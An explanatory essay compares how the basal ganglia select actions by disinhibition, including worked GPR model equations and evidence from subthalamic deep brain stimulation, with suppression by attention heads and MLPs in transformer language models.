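# Basal Ganglia Disinhibition as a Model for Suppression Circuits in Language Models

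## What selection means in a brain and in a language model

The basal ganglia are connected nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) deep in the brains of vertebrates. According to one influential account, they constantly inhibit every possible action and select one by lifting the inhibition from that action alone. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition, which means letting something act by inhibiting whatever inhibits it.

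Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also contain parts that suppress. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Researchers have found components in transformers that lower the score of a particular word or cancel the effect of another component. There seems to be no published study that fully compares this suppression with suppression in the basal ganglia. Both involve several candidates and one outcome, and in both it matters whether a single central mechanism selects among the candidates or the candidates suppress one another.

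### The selection problem

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, defined the selection problem behind the account, which arises whenever two or more competing systems need a limited resource at the same time. Their example is an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time, because all three need the same muscles. External causes, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as low energy reserves, together set each behaviour's salience, a single number for how much support the behaviour currently has.

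An animal should feed when hunger is its most pressing need and switch to drinking when thirst overtakes hunger. This may happen because it is getting thirstier, is nearly full, or keeps failing to get food. Even a weak sign of a predator should interrupt either activity, so salience cannot depend only on the strength of a stimulus. Inheritance and learning have to set how much weight each cause of a behaviour gets. Two behaviours conflict only when they need the same thing. Most people, as Redgrave and colleagues point out, can walk and chew gum at the same time.

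A selection mechanism must switch well between behaviours as well as choose the right one. Redgrave and colleagues list three properties of good switching. The first is clean switching, in which a competitor with a slight lead wins quickly and completely. The second is absence of distortion, which means that losers that are still active do not interfere with the winner's performance. The third is persistence, which prevents dithering. Eating reduces hunger, so an animal with no bias toward its current activity might leave its food for water after one mouthful and come back after one sip.

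### Three ways to settle a conflict

The simplest architecture fixes the order of priority in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots this way, as a stack of layers that each link sensors to motors and produce one kind of behaviour. The layers run in parallel and, as Prescott and Redgrave explain in *Layered control architectures*, no layer contains a central controller. A higher layer can inhibit a lower one's output and substitute its own, but not the reverse. An animal with escape at the top, drinking in the middle and feeding at the bottom would react quickly to danger, but it would drink before eating whenever it needed both, even if it was starving. Adult vertebrates are more flexible than that. Designers also find it hard to choose the right order when there are many layers.

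Some reflexes come close to having a fixed priority. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) describes the giant Mauthner cells in the brainstem of most fish, which fire when the fish turns suddenly to escape a predator. A fish without these cells can still make the turn, only slightly weaker or slower. The cells' main function may therefore be to shut down competing movements fast enough to keep them from interfering with the escape.

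A second architecture, distributed competition, has no fixed order and no separate selector. Every competitor inhibits every other and also excites the shared output, and the choice results from the links between competitors. Suppose that feeding has a salience of 10 and drinking a salience of 8, and that each one's activity equals its own salience minus the other's activity, with a floor of zero. The network can then settle only with feeding at 10 and drinking at 0. The numbers are invented, but Redgrave and colleagues describe this process: feeding's small lead weakens drinking, drinking then inhibits feeding less, and the lead grows. The outcome depends on the strength of the inhibition. If each competitor subtracted only half its activity from the other, the network would settle with feeding at 8 and drinking at 4, and the animal would try to do both at once. If each subtracted double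 its activity, whichever behaviour started first would hold the other at zero, so an animal already drinking would continue even though feeding has the higher salience.

The third architecture is central selection. Each competitor keeps its own connection to the muscles but also sends a signal of its salience to a separate switch, which helps the most salient competitor and inhibits the rest. The switch needs little more than inputs that carry each competitor's salience, a common scale for comparing them, and outputs that can enable the winner and disable the losers. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, stress that such a selector needs information only about how salient each option is, not about what the option is. They add that the brain may well have other ways of choosing that do not use salience.

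### The case for a central switch

Redgrave and colleagues gave two arguments for central selection. The better known concerns the amount of wiring and goes back to Snaith and Holland's *An investigation of two mediation strategies suitable for behavioural control* (1990). A network in which each of n competitors inhibits all the others needs n(n−1) links, while a central switch needs 2n, one in and one out for each competitor.

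| Competitors | Reciprocal inhibition, n(n−1) | Central switch, 2n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 11 | 110 | 22 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

With ten competitors, one design needs 90 links and the other needs 20. An eleventh competitor adds 20 links to the first design and 2 to the second. For the animal that only feeds, drinks and escapes, both designs need the same number of links. The argument therefore depends on scale and is stronger for large brains. Prescott notes that geometry prevents a large brain from keeping the dense connections of a small one, and suggests that growth in brain size may have forced vertebrates to evolve central selectors.

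The figure of 90 is based on a separate link for every pair, but at least one real circuit doesn't need that many. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* (Mysore and Kothari, 2020) reviews work on the barn owl's midbrain, where stimuli at different places compete for the owl's attention. If every pair of places had its own comparison circuit, the number of circuits would grow with the square of the number of places. The owl instead has a small set of inhibitory neurons that each respond to several scattered places, and different combinations of these neurons cover all the pairs. Competition without a central switch can therefore need much less circuitry than one link per pair.

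The second argument for a separate selector is modularity. If one component selects behaviour and others handle perception and movement, evolution or an engineer can improve any of them without disrupting the others. If selection instead emerges from the connections that control movement, a change that improves movement may also alter which behaviour is selected. Some animals do without a separate selector. According to Prescott's survey, the sea anemone *Actinia* produces both feeding and escape with a single nerve net by using impulses of different frequencies.

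How much of a vertebrate's selection passes through a central device remains an open question. Redgrave and colleagues themselves say that the basal ganglia do not do all of it, and that much of it is probably distributed across the brain. The brainstem alone can switch between basic behaviours in animals that have lost the forebrain and much of the midbrain, and Prescott thinks the mechanism may be neither a central switch nor reciprocal inhibition. The main rival theory, Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis, has no final arbiter. According to *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"*, potential actions compete in many regions at once, and a decision that begins in one region spreads to the others until they reach a "distributed consensus".

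Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. They found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere. This fits distributed selection, but it does not rule out a central selector, which could signal the rest of the brain just after releasing a movement. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reviews similar evidence of widespread choice activity and concludes that the circuit behind the competition is still poorly understood.

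*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* discusses Anil Seth's distinction between behaviour, which an observer sees, and mechanism, which is whatever inside the agent produces it. An observer can see an animal choose feeding over drinking, but this does not show that anything inside the animal compares the two options and picks one. Similarly, when a language model gives one answer and could have given another, this does not show that anything inside the model compared the two.

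### How a transformer reaches its next word

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Only one token can fill the next place in the text, so this step fits Redgrave and colleagues' definition of a selection problem well, although they did not have language models in mind.

A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to a computer's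 addressable memory, because components can write to one part of it and read from another.

The components that write to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and copies a weighted mix of information from them into the current position. One set of learned numbers determines how the head assigns these weights, and a separate set determines what it writes. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the MLP as a two-layer network that processes each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to a particular pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and single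 MLP neurons as the same kind of unit, since each adds an update to one shared space.

After the last layer, the model compares the final stream with a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The result for each token is its logit. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

logit of a token = contribution of the starting vector + contributions of all heads + contributions of all MLPs

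*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition and shows how researchers use it to measure how much each component contributes for or against a prediction. But the model rescales the stream before each component reads it and again before computing the logits, so the sum is exact only if the analyst treats the scale as fixed.

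A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The same study breaks down a prediction by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and finds two heads that consistently lower the score of the correct answer.

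Researchers describe the content of the stream as features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that stand for something recognizable, such as a familiar name, though Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. Models seem to hold more features than the stream has dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which features share the space by not being at right angles to each other.

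To find out what a component causes, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. In patching, they replace it with the same component's output on another prompt. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", but the answer changes to "France" when the researcher inserts one MLP's output from the prompt "Paris is in". Both methods can mislead. Setting an output to zero may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

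### Suppression as addition

In a simplified example, the stream holds only two numbers, the logits of "tea" and "coffee" in that order, and these are the only tokens in the vocabulary. Earlier components have brought the stream to (4, 3), so "tea" has a probability of about 73 per cent. A suppressing head then adds (−2, 0). The stream becomes (2, 3), and "coffee" now has a probability of about 73 per cent.

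The head subtracts 2 from the score for "tea" but doesn't block the 4 that earlier components wrote. If they had written 40, "tea" would have won by 38 to 3. Only the difference between the scores affects the probabilities, so a head that wrote (0, +2) would have produced the same ones. At the output, suppressing one of two candidates is therefore equivalent to promoting the other. The basal ganglia model that Prescott and colleagues put in a robot instead multiplies each action's command by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0 blocks the command completely, whether it was 4 or 40.

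Because of superposition, the head can also weaken features that have nothing to do with tea. If a later component reads a feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8), its reading falls from 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 before the head acts to 3.6 afterwards.

Transformer components can only add to the residual stream, but they multiply internally. A head's attention weights scale what it copies, and an MLP neuron can stay near zero until its pattern appears. One component can therefore suppress a later one by writing something to the stream that draws its attention elsewhere or keeps its neurons near zero. This makes disinhibition possible in a transformer.

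The shared stream also changes the wiring argument. Elhage and colleagues show that any two layers are implicitly connected through "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Ten components in ten successive layers therefore have 45 forward connections between them but need only ten sets of input weights and ten sets of output weights. That total of 20 matches the number of connections in the central switch design, without needing a switch. This comparison is an inference from their analysis, but it removes the main wiring-related reason to expect a central selector. The connections also run only forward. While the model computes one token, a later component can oppose an earlier one, but the earlier one cannot react, so the mutual inhibition in the feeding and drinking example has no exact counterpart.

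A transformer runs short of room in its residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading information and writing its negative. Clearing space need not involve choosing between candidates, so a negative contribution alone is weak evidence of selection.

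The modularity argument is also somewhat weaker for language models. Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so a change in one component can come with matching changes elsewhere. A tangled design is therefore probably less of a handicap in training than in evolution or engineering, though this too is an inference.

### Four tests

Four claims in the account by Redgrave and colleagues can serve as tests of any suppression mechanism. Applying them to transformers is an inference, and a mechanism may pass some tests and fail others.

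1. Inhibition is present at rest. In the brain this is tonic inhibition, which continues even when nothing is happening. A transformer computes nothing between tokens and so has no resting state in time. The nearest equivalent is suppression that is active by default, across ordinary prompts, before anything in the text calls for it.

2. Release works by inhibiting the inhibitor. In the tea example, a component could restore the lost 2 points by adding them directly, or by stopping the suppressing head from writing −2. The logits would be identical. Ablation separates the cases: with the suppressing head gone, a component that adds directly still adds its 2 points, while one that works by disinhibition has nothing left to do.

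3. The selector is separate from the competitors. Removing it should spoil the choice and leave each competitor able to produce its own output. In a distributed network there is no such part to remove.

4. Competitors have a common scale of support. Mysore and Kothari treat this as a reasonable requirement for any lawful comparison between options, and add that the scale can be local to one brain area. Logits give a transformer a common scale at its output. Whether candidates share one earlier, in the middle layers, is a separate question for each mechanism.

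## How the basal ganglia release one action and hold back the rest

The basal ganglia inhibit their targets even when the animal is at rest. Most of their output to the rest of the brain comes from two nuclei, the internal segment of the globus pallidus (GPi) and the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr), which neuroscientists call the output nuclei. Humphries and Gurney (2021), in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, describe the neurons in these nuclei as persistently active, firing about 60 spikes (electrical pulses) per second in primates. Each spike releases GABA, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron less likely to fire, so a single output neuron inhibits its targets about every 17 milliseconds. The targets include the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and brainstem centres for eye movements, walking, posture and swallowing.

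This tonic inhibition most likely keeps motor programmes from starting when the animal does not intend them, according to *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* (Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones, 2013). A motor programme is a ready-made pattern of muscle commands, such as the one for swallowing, and networks in the brainstem or spinal cord generate many of these programmes. On this account, a programme can start only once the inhibition on it drops. The arrangement is very old, since the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from other vertebrates about 560 million years ago, has nearly the same basal ganglia circuit as a mammal. Mammals have far more movements to choose from, and Grillner and colleagues suggest that evolution accommodated these by adding copies of the circuit rather than redesigning it.

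### What happens when the inhibition lifts

Redgrave and colleagues describe two ways of using drugs in rats to remove the inhibition of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head toward things. Muscimol mimics GABA, so injecting it into the substantia nigra quiets the output neurons there. Picrotoxin blocks GABA's effect, so injecting it into the colliculus leaves the output neurons firing but stops them from inhibiting their targets. After either injection, the rats seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they could. They also seemed unable to get used to repeated touches. Monkeys given similar treatments made compulsive eye movements.

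The touch determined where the rats turned, and both drugs left them unable to ignore it. Too much inhibition instead stops the basal ganglia from releasing any channel, which causes akinesia, an inability to start moving that only very salient stimuli can overcome.

The inhibition also seems specific to particular actions. In an experiment that Prescott and colleagues cite, researchers used light to activate SNr cells that fired in time with a rat's eating and drinking movements. The rat stopped licking but kept blinking and whisking, even though the colliculus helps control those movements too.

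By the late 1990s, many researchers had concluded that the basal ganglia select movements but do not initiate them. Humphries and Gurney point out that this explained how stimulating neurons in the basal ganglia could immediately evoke a movement, even though damage there did not prevent movement.

### From disinhibition to selection

The input side of the basal ganglia is mostly the striatum, a large nucleus beneath the cortex. Its main neurons also release GABA. When they fire, they inhibit output neurons, which then stop inhibiting their own targets. In *Disinhibition as a basic process in the expression of striatal functions. I*, Chevalier, Vacher and colleagues (1985) studied this chain from the striatum through the substantia nigra to neurons in the colliculus that project to the spinal cord and the diencephalon, the region that contains the thalamus. In a companion paper, Deniau and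 Chevalier followed the chain to thalamic cells that project to the cortex. Chevalier and Deniau described the general idea again in 1990, under the same title.

Disinhibition explains how the striatum can release an action, but not how the circuit picks one action or what happens to the others. Jonathan Mink addressed both questions in a 1996 review subtitled "Focused selection and inhibition of competing motor programs". His proposal, developed earlier with Thomas Thach, combines narrow inhibition of the output neurons for one action with broad excitation of the output neurons for all actions. The chosen action's output neurons fire less, which releases it, while the rest fire more and hold back the competing actions. Modellers call this an off-centre, on-surround network.

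The timing of the two signals may also help. Redgrave and colleagues cite evidence, reviewed by Mink, that the broad excitation reaches the output nuclei before the narrow inhibition. They suggest that this early excitation briefly interrupts whatever the animal is doing, which makes it easier to select a new action.

Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave turned these ideas into the GPR model, which they published in two papers in 2001. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* reinterprets the anatomy as a mechanism for comparing saliences. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* provides the mathematics and simulations.

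In the model, each action has its own channel, a group of neurons in each nucleus that represents only that action. As evidence, *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* cites a map of the body in the striatum, with separate regions for arm, leg and face, that persists through the whole circuit. It also cites a finding that output neurons for the same action sit close together.

### The circuit, nucleus by nucleus

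Each channel's salience enters the model at the striatum and at the much smaller subthalamic nucleus (STN). The model divides the striatum's neurons into two populations by which dopamine receptor they mainly carry.

The D1 neurons inhibit the output nuclei through separate channels, so the D1 neurons for feeding inhibit only the output neurons for feeding. Weak input does not make D1 neurons fire, because striatal neurons rest far below their firing threshold and need a lot of simultaneous input to reach it.

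The subthalamic nucleus is the only source of excitation within the basal ganglia, and it isn't selective. *Integrating Brain and Biomechanical Models* (James, Papapavlou and colleagues, 2018) uses the GPR model to control a simulated eye. The model adds up subthalamic activity over all channels and delivers the total to each one. A strong request to feed therefore excites the output neurons for feeding, drinking and escape, but inhibits only those for feeding.

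The D2 population inhibits the external segment of the globus pallidus (GPe), which in turn inhibits both the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei. In the GPR model, this route regulates the part of the circuit that selects actions. Like the output nuclei, the GPe receives narrow inhibition from the striatum and broad excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, but its signals stay within the basal ganglia. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, explain that the GPe therefore cannot select actions directly, and they call the route a control pathway. An older and still common account treats it instead as a brake that opposes the D1 route.

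The model simplifies the anatomy. Researchers have since found at least two kinds of neuron in the GPe, one of which projects back to the striatum, and have updated the model to include them. Humphries and Gurney say the model was known from the outset to be flawed and should be judged by its usefulness.

### The equations

A single unit represents each channel in each nucleus. Its activation, a, moves toward its total input, u, at a speed set by a time constant, τ:

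τ × (rate of change of a) = u − a

Once the unit settles, a equals u, and its output is a minus a threshold, or zero if that difference is negative. Striatal units have a positive threshold, so they stay silent until their input exceeds it. Units in the other nuclei have negative thresholds, so they fire even without input, which is how the model represents tonic activity.

Nengo, a software package for simulating neurons, includes a version of the model with the 2001 weights. For channel i with salience sᵢ, its settled outputs are:

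D1ᵢ = max(0, 1.2sᵢ − 0.2)

D2ᵢ = max(0, 0.8sᵢ − 0.2)

STNᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − GPeᵢ + 0.25)

GPeᵢ = max(0, 0.9T − D2ᵢ + 0.2)

yᵢ = max(0, 0.9T − 0.3GPeᵢ − D1ᵢ + 0.2)

Here T is the total subthalamic output over all channels, and yᵢ is the inhibition that the output nuclei send to action i. The factors 1.2 and 0.8 reflect a moderate level of dopamine. James and colleagues also cap most units' outputs at 1, but Nengo's functions and the calculations below do not.

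At rest, every salience is zero and the striatum is inactive. With three channels, each subthalamic unit settles at 0.05 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.014, and each GPe unit at 0.236, which gives an output of about 0.166 per channel. With five channels, the same equations give 0.169, the resting value Prescott and colleagues report for the five-channel version in their robot.

### A worked example

Suppose that the animal from the previous section has a salience of 0.8 for feeding, 0.5 for drinking and 0.2 for escape.

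The striatal values follow directly from the saliences. The subthalamic nucleus and the GPe depend on each other, so their equations have to be solved together. Substituting the GPe equation into the subthalamic one gives, for any channel where both are active:

STNᵢ = sᵢ + D2ᵢ + 0.05 − 0.9T

This is negative for escape, so its subthalamic unit is silent. Adding the equations for feeding and drinking gives T = 2.04 − 1.8T, so T is about 0.729. Every output channel therefore receives excitation of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656.

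| | Feeding | Drinking | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D1 striatum | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| D2 striatum | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 0.634 | 0.094 | 0 |
| GPe | 0.416 | 0.656 | 0.856 |
| Output, y | 0 | 0.259 | 0.559 |
| Output at rest | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

Feeding's output would be 0.656 − 0.125 − 0.760 + 0.2 = −0.029, which the floor raises to zero, so its target is not inhibited at all. Drinking and escape get the same excitation as feeding but less striatal inhibition to offset it, so the output nuclei inhibit them more than at rest. Inhibition of drinking has risen by more than half, and inhibition of escape has more than tripled.

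Prescott and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2006 robot, where the average output of losing channels was 34 to 82 per cent higher when the robot was selecting an action than when it was idle. They compare this with recordings from rats by Gulley and colleagues, in which 79 per cent of movement-related SNr cells fired more during movement and 21 per cent fired less. This split is what we would expect if most channels lose at any moment, but it is indirect evidence because it does not show which action each cell represents.

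To turn these outputs into behaviour, the robot multiplies each action's motor command by a gate:

gate = 1 − (output ÷ resting output), limited to values between 0 and 1

An output at or above the resting level closes the gate, and an output of zero opens it fully. In the example, the gate for feeding is fully open (1) and the other two are closed (0).

Halving all three saliences changes the outcome even though their ratios stay the same. Feeding's output becomes 0.092, so its gate opens only 45 per cent, while drinking and escape remain blocked. A rule that always picks the largest salience would make the same choice in both cases. In the GPR model, the overall level of salience also matters, so an animal with only weak reasons to act may do very little.

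### When two actions are nearly tied

If drinking's salience rises from 0.5 to 0.78 while feeding stays at 0.8 and escape at 0.2, the outputs become about 0.084 for feeding, 0.104 for drinking and 0.672 for escape. The circuit strongly suppresses escape but fully releases neither feeding nor drinking. The gate for feeding is 49 per cent open and the gate for drinking 37 per cent, so the animal would attempt a weakened mixture of the two.

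This falls short of clean switching. With feeding at 0.8 and escape at 0.2, the equations give three ranges for drinking:

| Salience of drinking | Feeding | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.57 | Fully released | Blocked |
| About 0.57 to 0.67 | Partly released | Blocked |
| About 0.67 to 0.8 | Partly released | Partly released |

With Nengo's weights, the core circuit slightly shrinks the difference between two channels whose units are all active. The gap in output is 0.96 times the gap in salience, so the 0.02 lead in the example becomes 0.019. The circuit raises or lowers all the outputs together, so in an easy contest the winner falls to the floor and the losers end up above the resting level. In a close contest, both leaders end up between those two levels. *Selection of cortical dynamics for motor behaviour by the basal ganglia* (Mannella and Baldassarre, 2015) instead describes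 the GPR mechanism as turning small differences in the striatum into larger ones at the output.

Feedback from outside the basal ganglia can widen the gap between the released channel and its competitors. In Mannella and Baldassarre's model, a released channel excites its part of the cortex, which strengthens that channel's input to the basal ganglia. Humphries and Gurney's extended GPR model adds a similar loop and lets the channels inhibit one another in the thalamus. The loop makes selection somewhat persistent. When Prescott and colleagues simulated two competing channels, the one that became active first won up to 10 per cent more contests than its rival. But even the extended model never selected cleanly between two strong and evenly matched competitors.

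Nengo's version of the thalamus gives each action a constant drive of 1 and subtracts three times the basal ganglia output. In the close contest, that leaves feeding with 0.747, drinking with 0.689 and escape below zero. Each action then subtracts the activity of the others, through the reciprocal inhibition described in the previous section, and the network settles with feeding at 0.747 and drinking at 0.

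Central selection and distributed competition can thus work in sequence. The central device rules out escape, and the two remaining candidates then compete. Redgrave and colleagues also expected reciprocal inhibition inside the basal ganglia, where the competitors are close together and need little wiring. A central selector can therefore be a small distributed network that receives signals from a large brain, rather than a single comparing unit.

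### How a switch happens

Suppose the animal is feeding. The salience of feeding is 0.7, and the saliences of drinking and escape are both zero. The output for feeding is 0, and the outputs for the other two are both 0.508. A predator then appears, and the salience of escape jumps to 0.9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation reaching every output channel | 0.526 | 0.829 |
| D1 inhibition on feeding's output | 0.640 | 0.640 |
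| D1 inhibition on escape's output | 0 | 0.880 |
| Output to feeding | 0 | 0.189 |
| Output to escape | 0.508 | 0 |

The animal is as hungry as before, and the striatum inhibits feeding's output neurons just as strongly. Feeding stops because the request to escape increases total subthalamic activity, which excites the output neurons for every action, and the striatal inhibition of feeding's neurons can no longer offset it. Escape's output neurons are also excited, but they receive enough striatal inhibition to overcome it. The circuit therefore needs no separate command to stop feeding. Humphries and Gurney present this as one of the model's main contributions, since earlier diagrams of the basal ganglia did not explain how the animal switches between actions.

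### Why more competitors do not jam the circuit

The broad subthalamic excitation that holds back losing actions grows with each new competing request, but the striatal inhibition that releases the winning action stays the same. With enough competing requests, the excitation should overwhelm the inhibition and block every action.

The loop between the subthalamic nucleus and the external globus pallidus (GPe) limits total subthalamic activity. When this activity rises, it excites every GPe channel more, and the GPe then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus more strongly. James and colleagues compare the loop to automatic gain control, which keeps a radio's volume steady when the signal gets stronger. Gurney and colleagues call the result capacity scaling.

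The mathematics is short. Suppose that n channels are active, and let xᵢ stand for sᵢ + D2ᵢ + 0.05, the part of each channel's subthalamic output that does not depend on T. Adding up the channels gives:

T = (sum of the xᵢ) ÷ (1 + 0.9n)

Each new competitor increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the excitation that each output channel receives, 0.9T, never exceeds the average of the xᵢ and approaches it as n grows. Without the loop, T would be the sum of sᵢ + 0.25 over all channels, which has no upper limit.

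The next table applies this to one action with a salience of 0.8 and a growing number of rivals, each at 0.5. The third column shows the results without the GPe's inhibition of the subthalamic nucleus, with everything else unchanged.

| Channels | Excitation with the loop | Excitation without the loop | Winner's output with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.656 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 2.30 | 0 |
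| 10 | 0.724 | 7.02 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.747 | 67.8 | 0.035 |

The winner's striatal inhibition is 0.76 in every row. With the loop, this keeps the winner's gate about 80 per cent open even against 99 rivals. Without the loop, it is far too little even against one. Some of that failure comes from using thresholds suited to a circuit with the loop. A designer could adjust them for a particular number of rivals, but no fixed setting would work for every number, and an animal's options change from moment to moment.

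A central switch therefore needs a way to adjust for how many competitors are active, which the comparison of connection counts leaves out. In the GPR model, an entire nucleus makes much of this adjustment.

### Permission and drive

Lifting an inhibition and adding an excitation can have exactly the same effect. Suppose that an inhibitor normally sends 10 units to a target, that the target receives a drive of D from elsewhere, and that the striatum reduces the inhibitor's output by S. If nothing in the system has a floor, the target's activity is:

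D − (10 − S) = D − 10 + S

Exciting S directly would produce the same result, because disinhibition is equivalent to excitation in a purely linear system. This is why the two ways of restoring the lost points in the tea and coffee example gave identical logits.

Neurons cannot fire less than zero times per second, so the inhibitor's output becomes max(0, 10 − S). The target's activity becomes its drive minus that output, also with a floor of zero. The next table compares reducing the inhibition with leaving it at 10 and adding excitation of the same size.

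| Size of the change | Drive 6: less inhibition | Drive 6: more excitation | Drive 0: less inhibition | Drive 0: more excitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 10 |

Disinhibition and excitation have the same effect on a target until no inhibition is left to remove. Beyond that point, only excitation can raise the target's activity above the level set by its own drive. Excitation can also activate a target that has no drive. Disinhibition therefore allows an action but relies on the target's own drive to produce it. This holds only if the inhibitor's output has a floor and the target has its own source of drive.

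In the account by Redgrave and colleagues, the drive comes through the competitors' own connections to the brain's motor centres. Many of the signals to the basal ganglia seem to travel along thin side branches of those connections. For example, some neurons in the colliculus project both to the brainstem areas that turn the head and, through the thalamus, to the striatum. The direct connection can carry the details of the movement, so the basal ganglia need only control whether that signal gets through. The rats on muscimol and picrotoxin fit this account, since their behaviour depended on what touched them.

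In the robot, commands and their release are explicitly separate. Each of its five behaviours continuously computes its own target wheel speeds and gripper position, and the basal ganglia model supplies only the gates that multiply these commands. Opening a gate therefore has no effect if the behaviour's command is zero. In Nengo's thalamus, by contrast, every action receives the same constant drive, so releasing an action is enough to activate it, and an observer who saw only the final output could mistake the release for a command.

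Whether real output neurons multiply or subtract is a separate question. As in the tea example, a strong enough drive can overcome subtraction but not a closed multiplicative gate. Prescott and colleagues favour multiplication, partly because electron microscope images of rat tissue show SNr axons ending on or near the cell bodies of collicular neurons. Theoretical work suggests that inhibition there scales a neuron's response rather than subtracting from it. The fact that akinetic animals still move for a very salient stimulus could point toward subtraction, but it could also fit a multiplicative gate if a strong enough stimulus gets the striatum to open it.

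## How conflict, evidence and dopamine change the threshold for release

In the GPR circuit, excitation from the subthalamic nucleus sets the threshold that striatal inhibition has to overcome. In the earlier example, increasing the salience of drinking from 0.5 to 0.78 raises this threshold from 0.656 to 0.818, so feeding needs more striatal inhibition to be released.

### A brake for close decisions

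The subthalamic nucleus gets some of its input directly from the cortex, through a connection called the hyperdirect pathway because it bypasses the striatum. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, describe this pathway as a fast route to a broad pause. A cortical signal crosses a single synapse to reach the nucleus, which then strengthens the basal ganglia's inhibitory output. Some of the fibres come from frontal areas that seem to register conflict, surprise or negative feedback, such as the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex.

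*Hold your horses* (Frank, 2006) presents a neural network model in which the subthalamic nucleus affects the timing of responses. When the cortex supports two responses about equally, the conflict makes the subthalamic nucleus more active, which delays every response. Evidence keeps arriving during the delay, and the circuit releases one response once it has enough support over the other. According to Frank's laboratory, LNCC, the delay amounts to a higher decision threshold, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before committing to a choice.

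The brake helps only if the extra time brings new information. If the saliences are fixed, as in the feeding and drinking examples, waiting would not break a tie. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) uses a later version of the model to apply the same pause to tasks where a person must override an automatic response, such as looking toward a light that has just appeared.

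### What happens when stimulation disrupts the brake

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that supply dopamine, and one of its treatments, deep brain stimulation, gave Frank a way to test the model. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients, most often in the subthalamic nucleus. The electrodes deliver more than 100 pulses a second, which relieves the movement symptoms. Herz and colleagues liken the stimulation to a lesion because it weakens the cortex's influence on the nucleus. If conflict acts through the subthalamic nucleus, patients should stop slowing down for close choices when the stimulator is on.

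Frank and colleagues tested this in 2007 by asking people to choose between stimuli with different chances of reward. Choosing between an 80 per cent chance and a 70 per cent chance was hard, and choosing between chances further apart was easier. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reports that healthy older people slowed down for the hard choices. So did patients who had not had surgery, with or without medication, and patients who had had surgery but had the stimulator off. With the stimulator on, patients responded faster to hard choices than to easy ones, particularly when the options had a high chance of reward.

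Losing the brake explains why these patients did not slow down, but not why they sped up. They may have sped up because, when two strong candidates race toward a fixed threshold, one of them tends to reach it sooner than a single strong candidate would. According to ModelDB, an archive of computational models, Frank's network reproduces the patients' behaviour with stimulation on and off.

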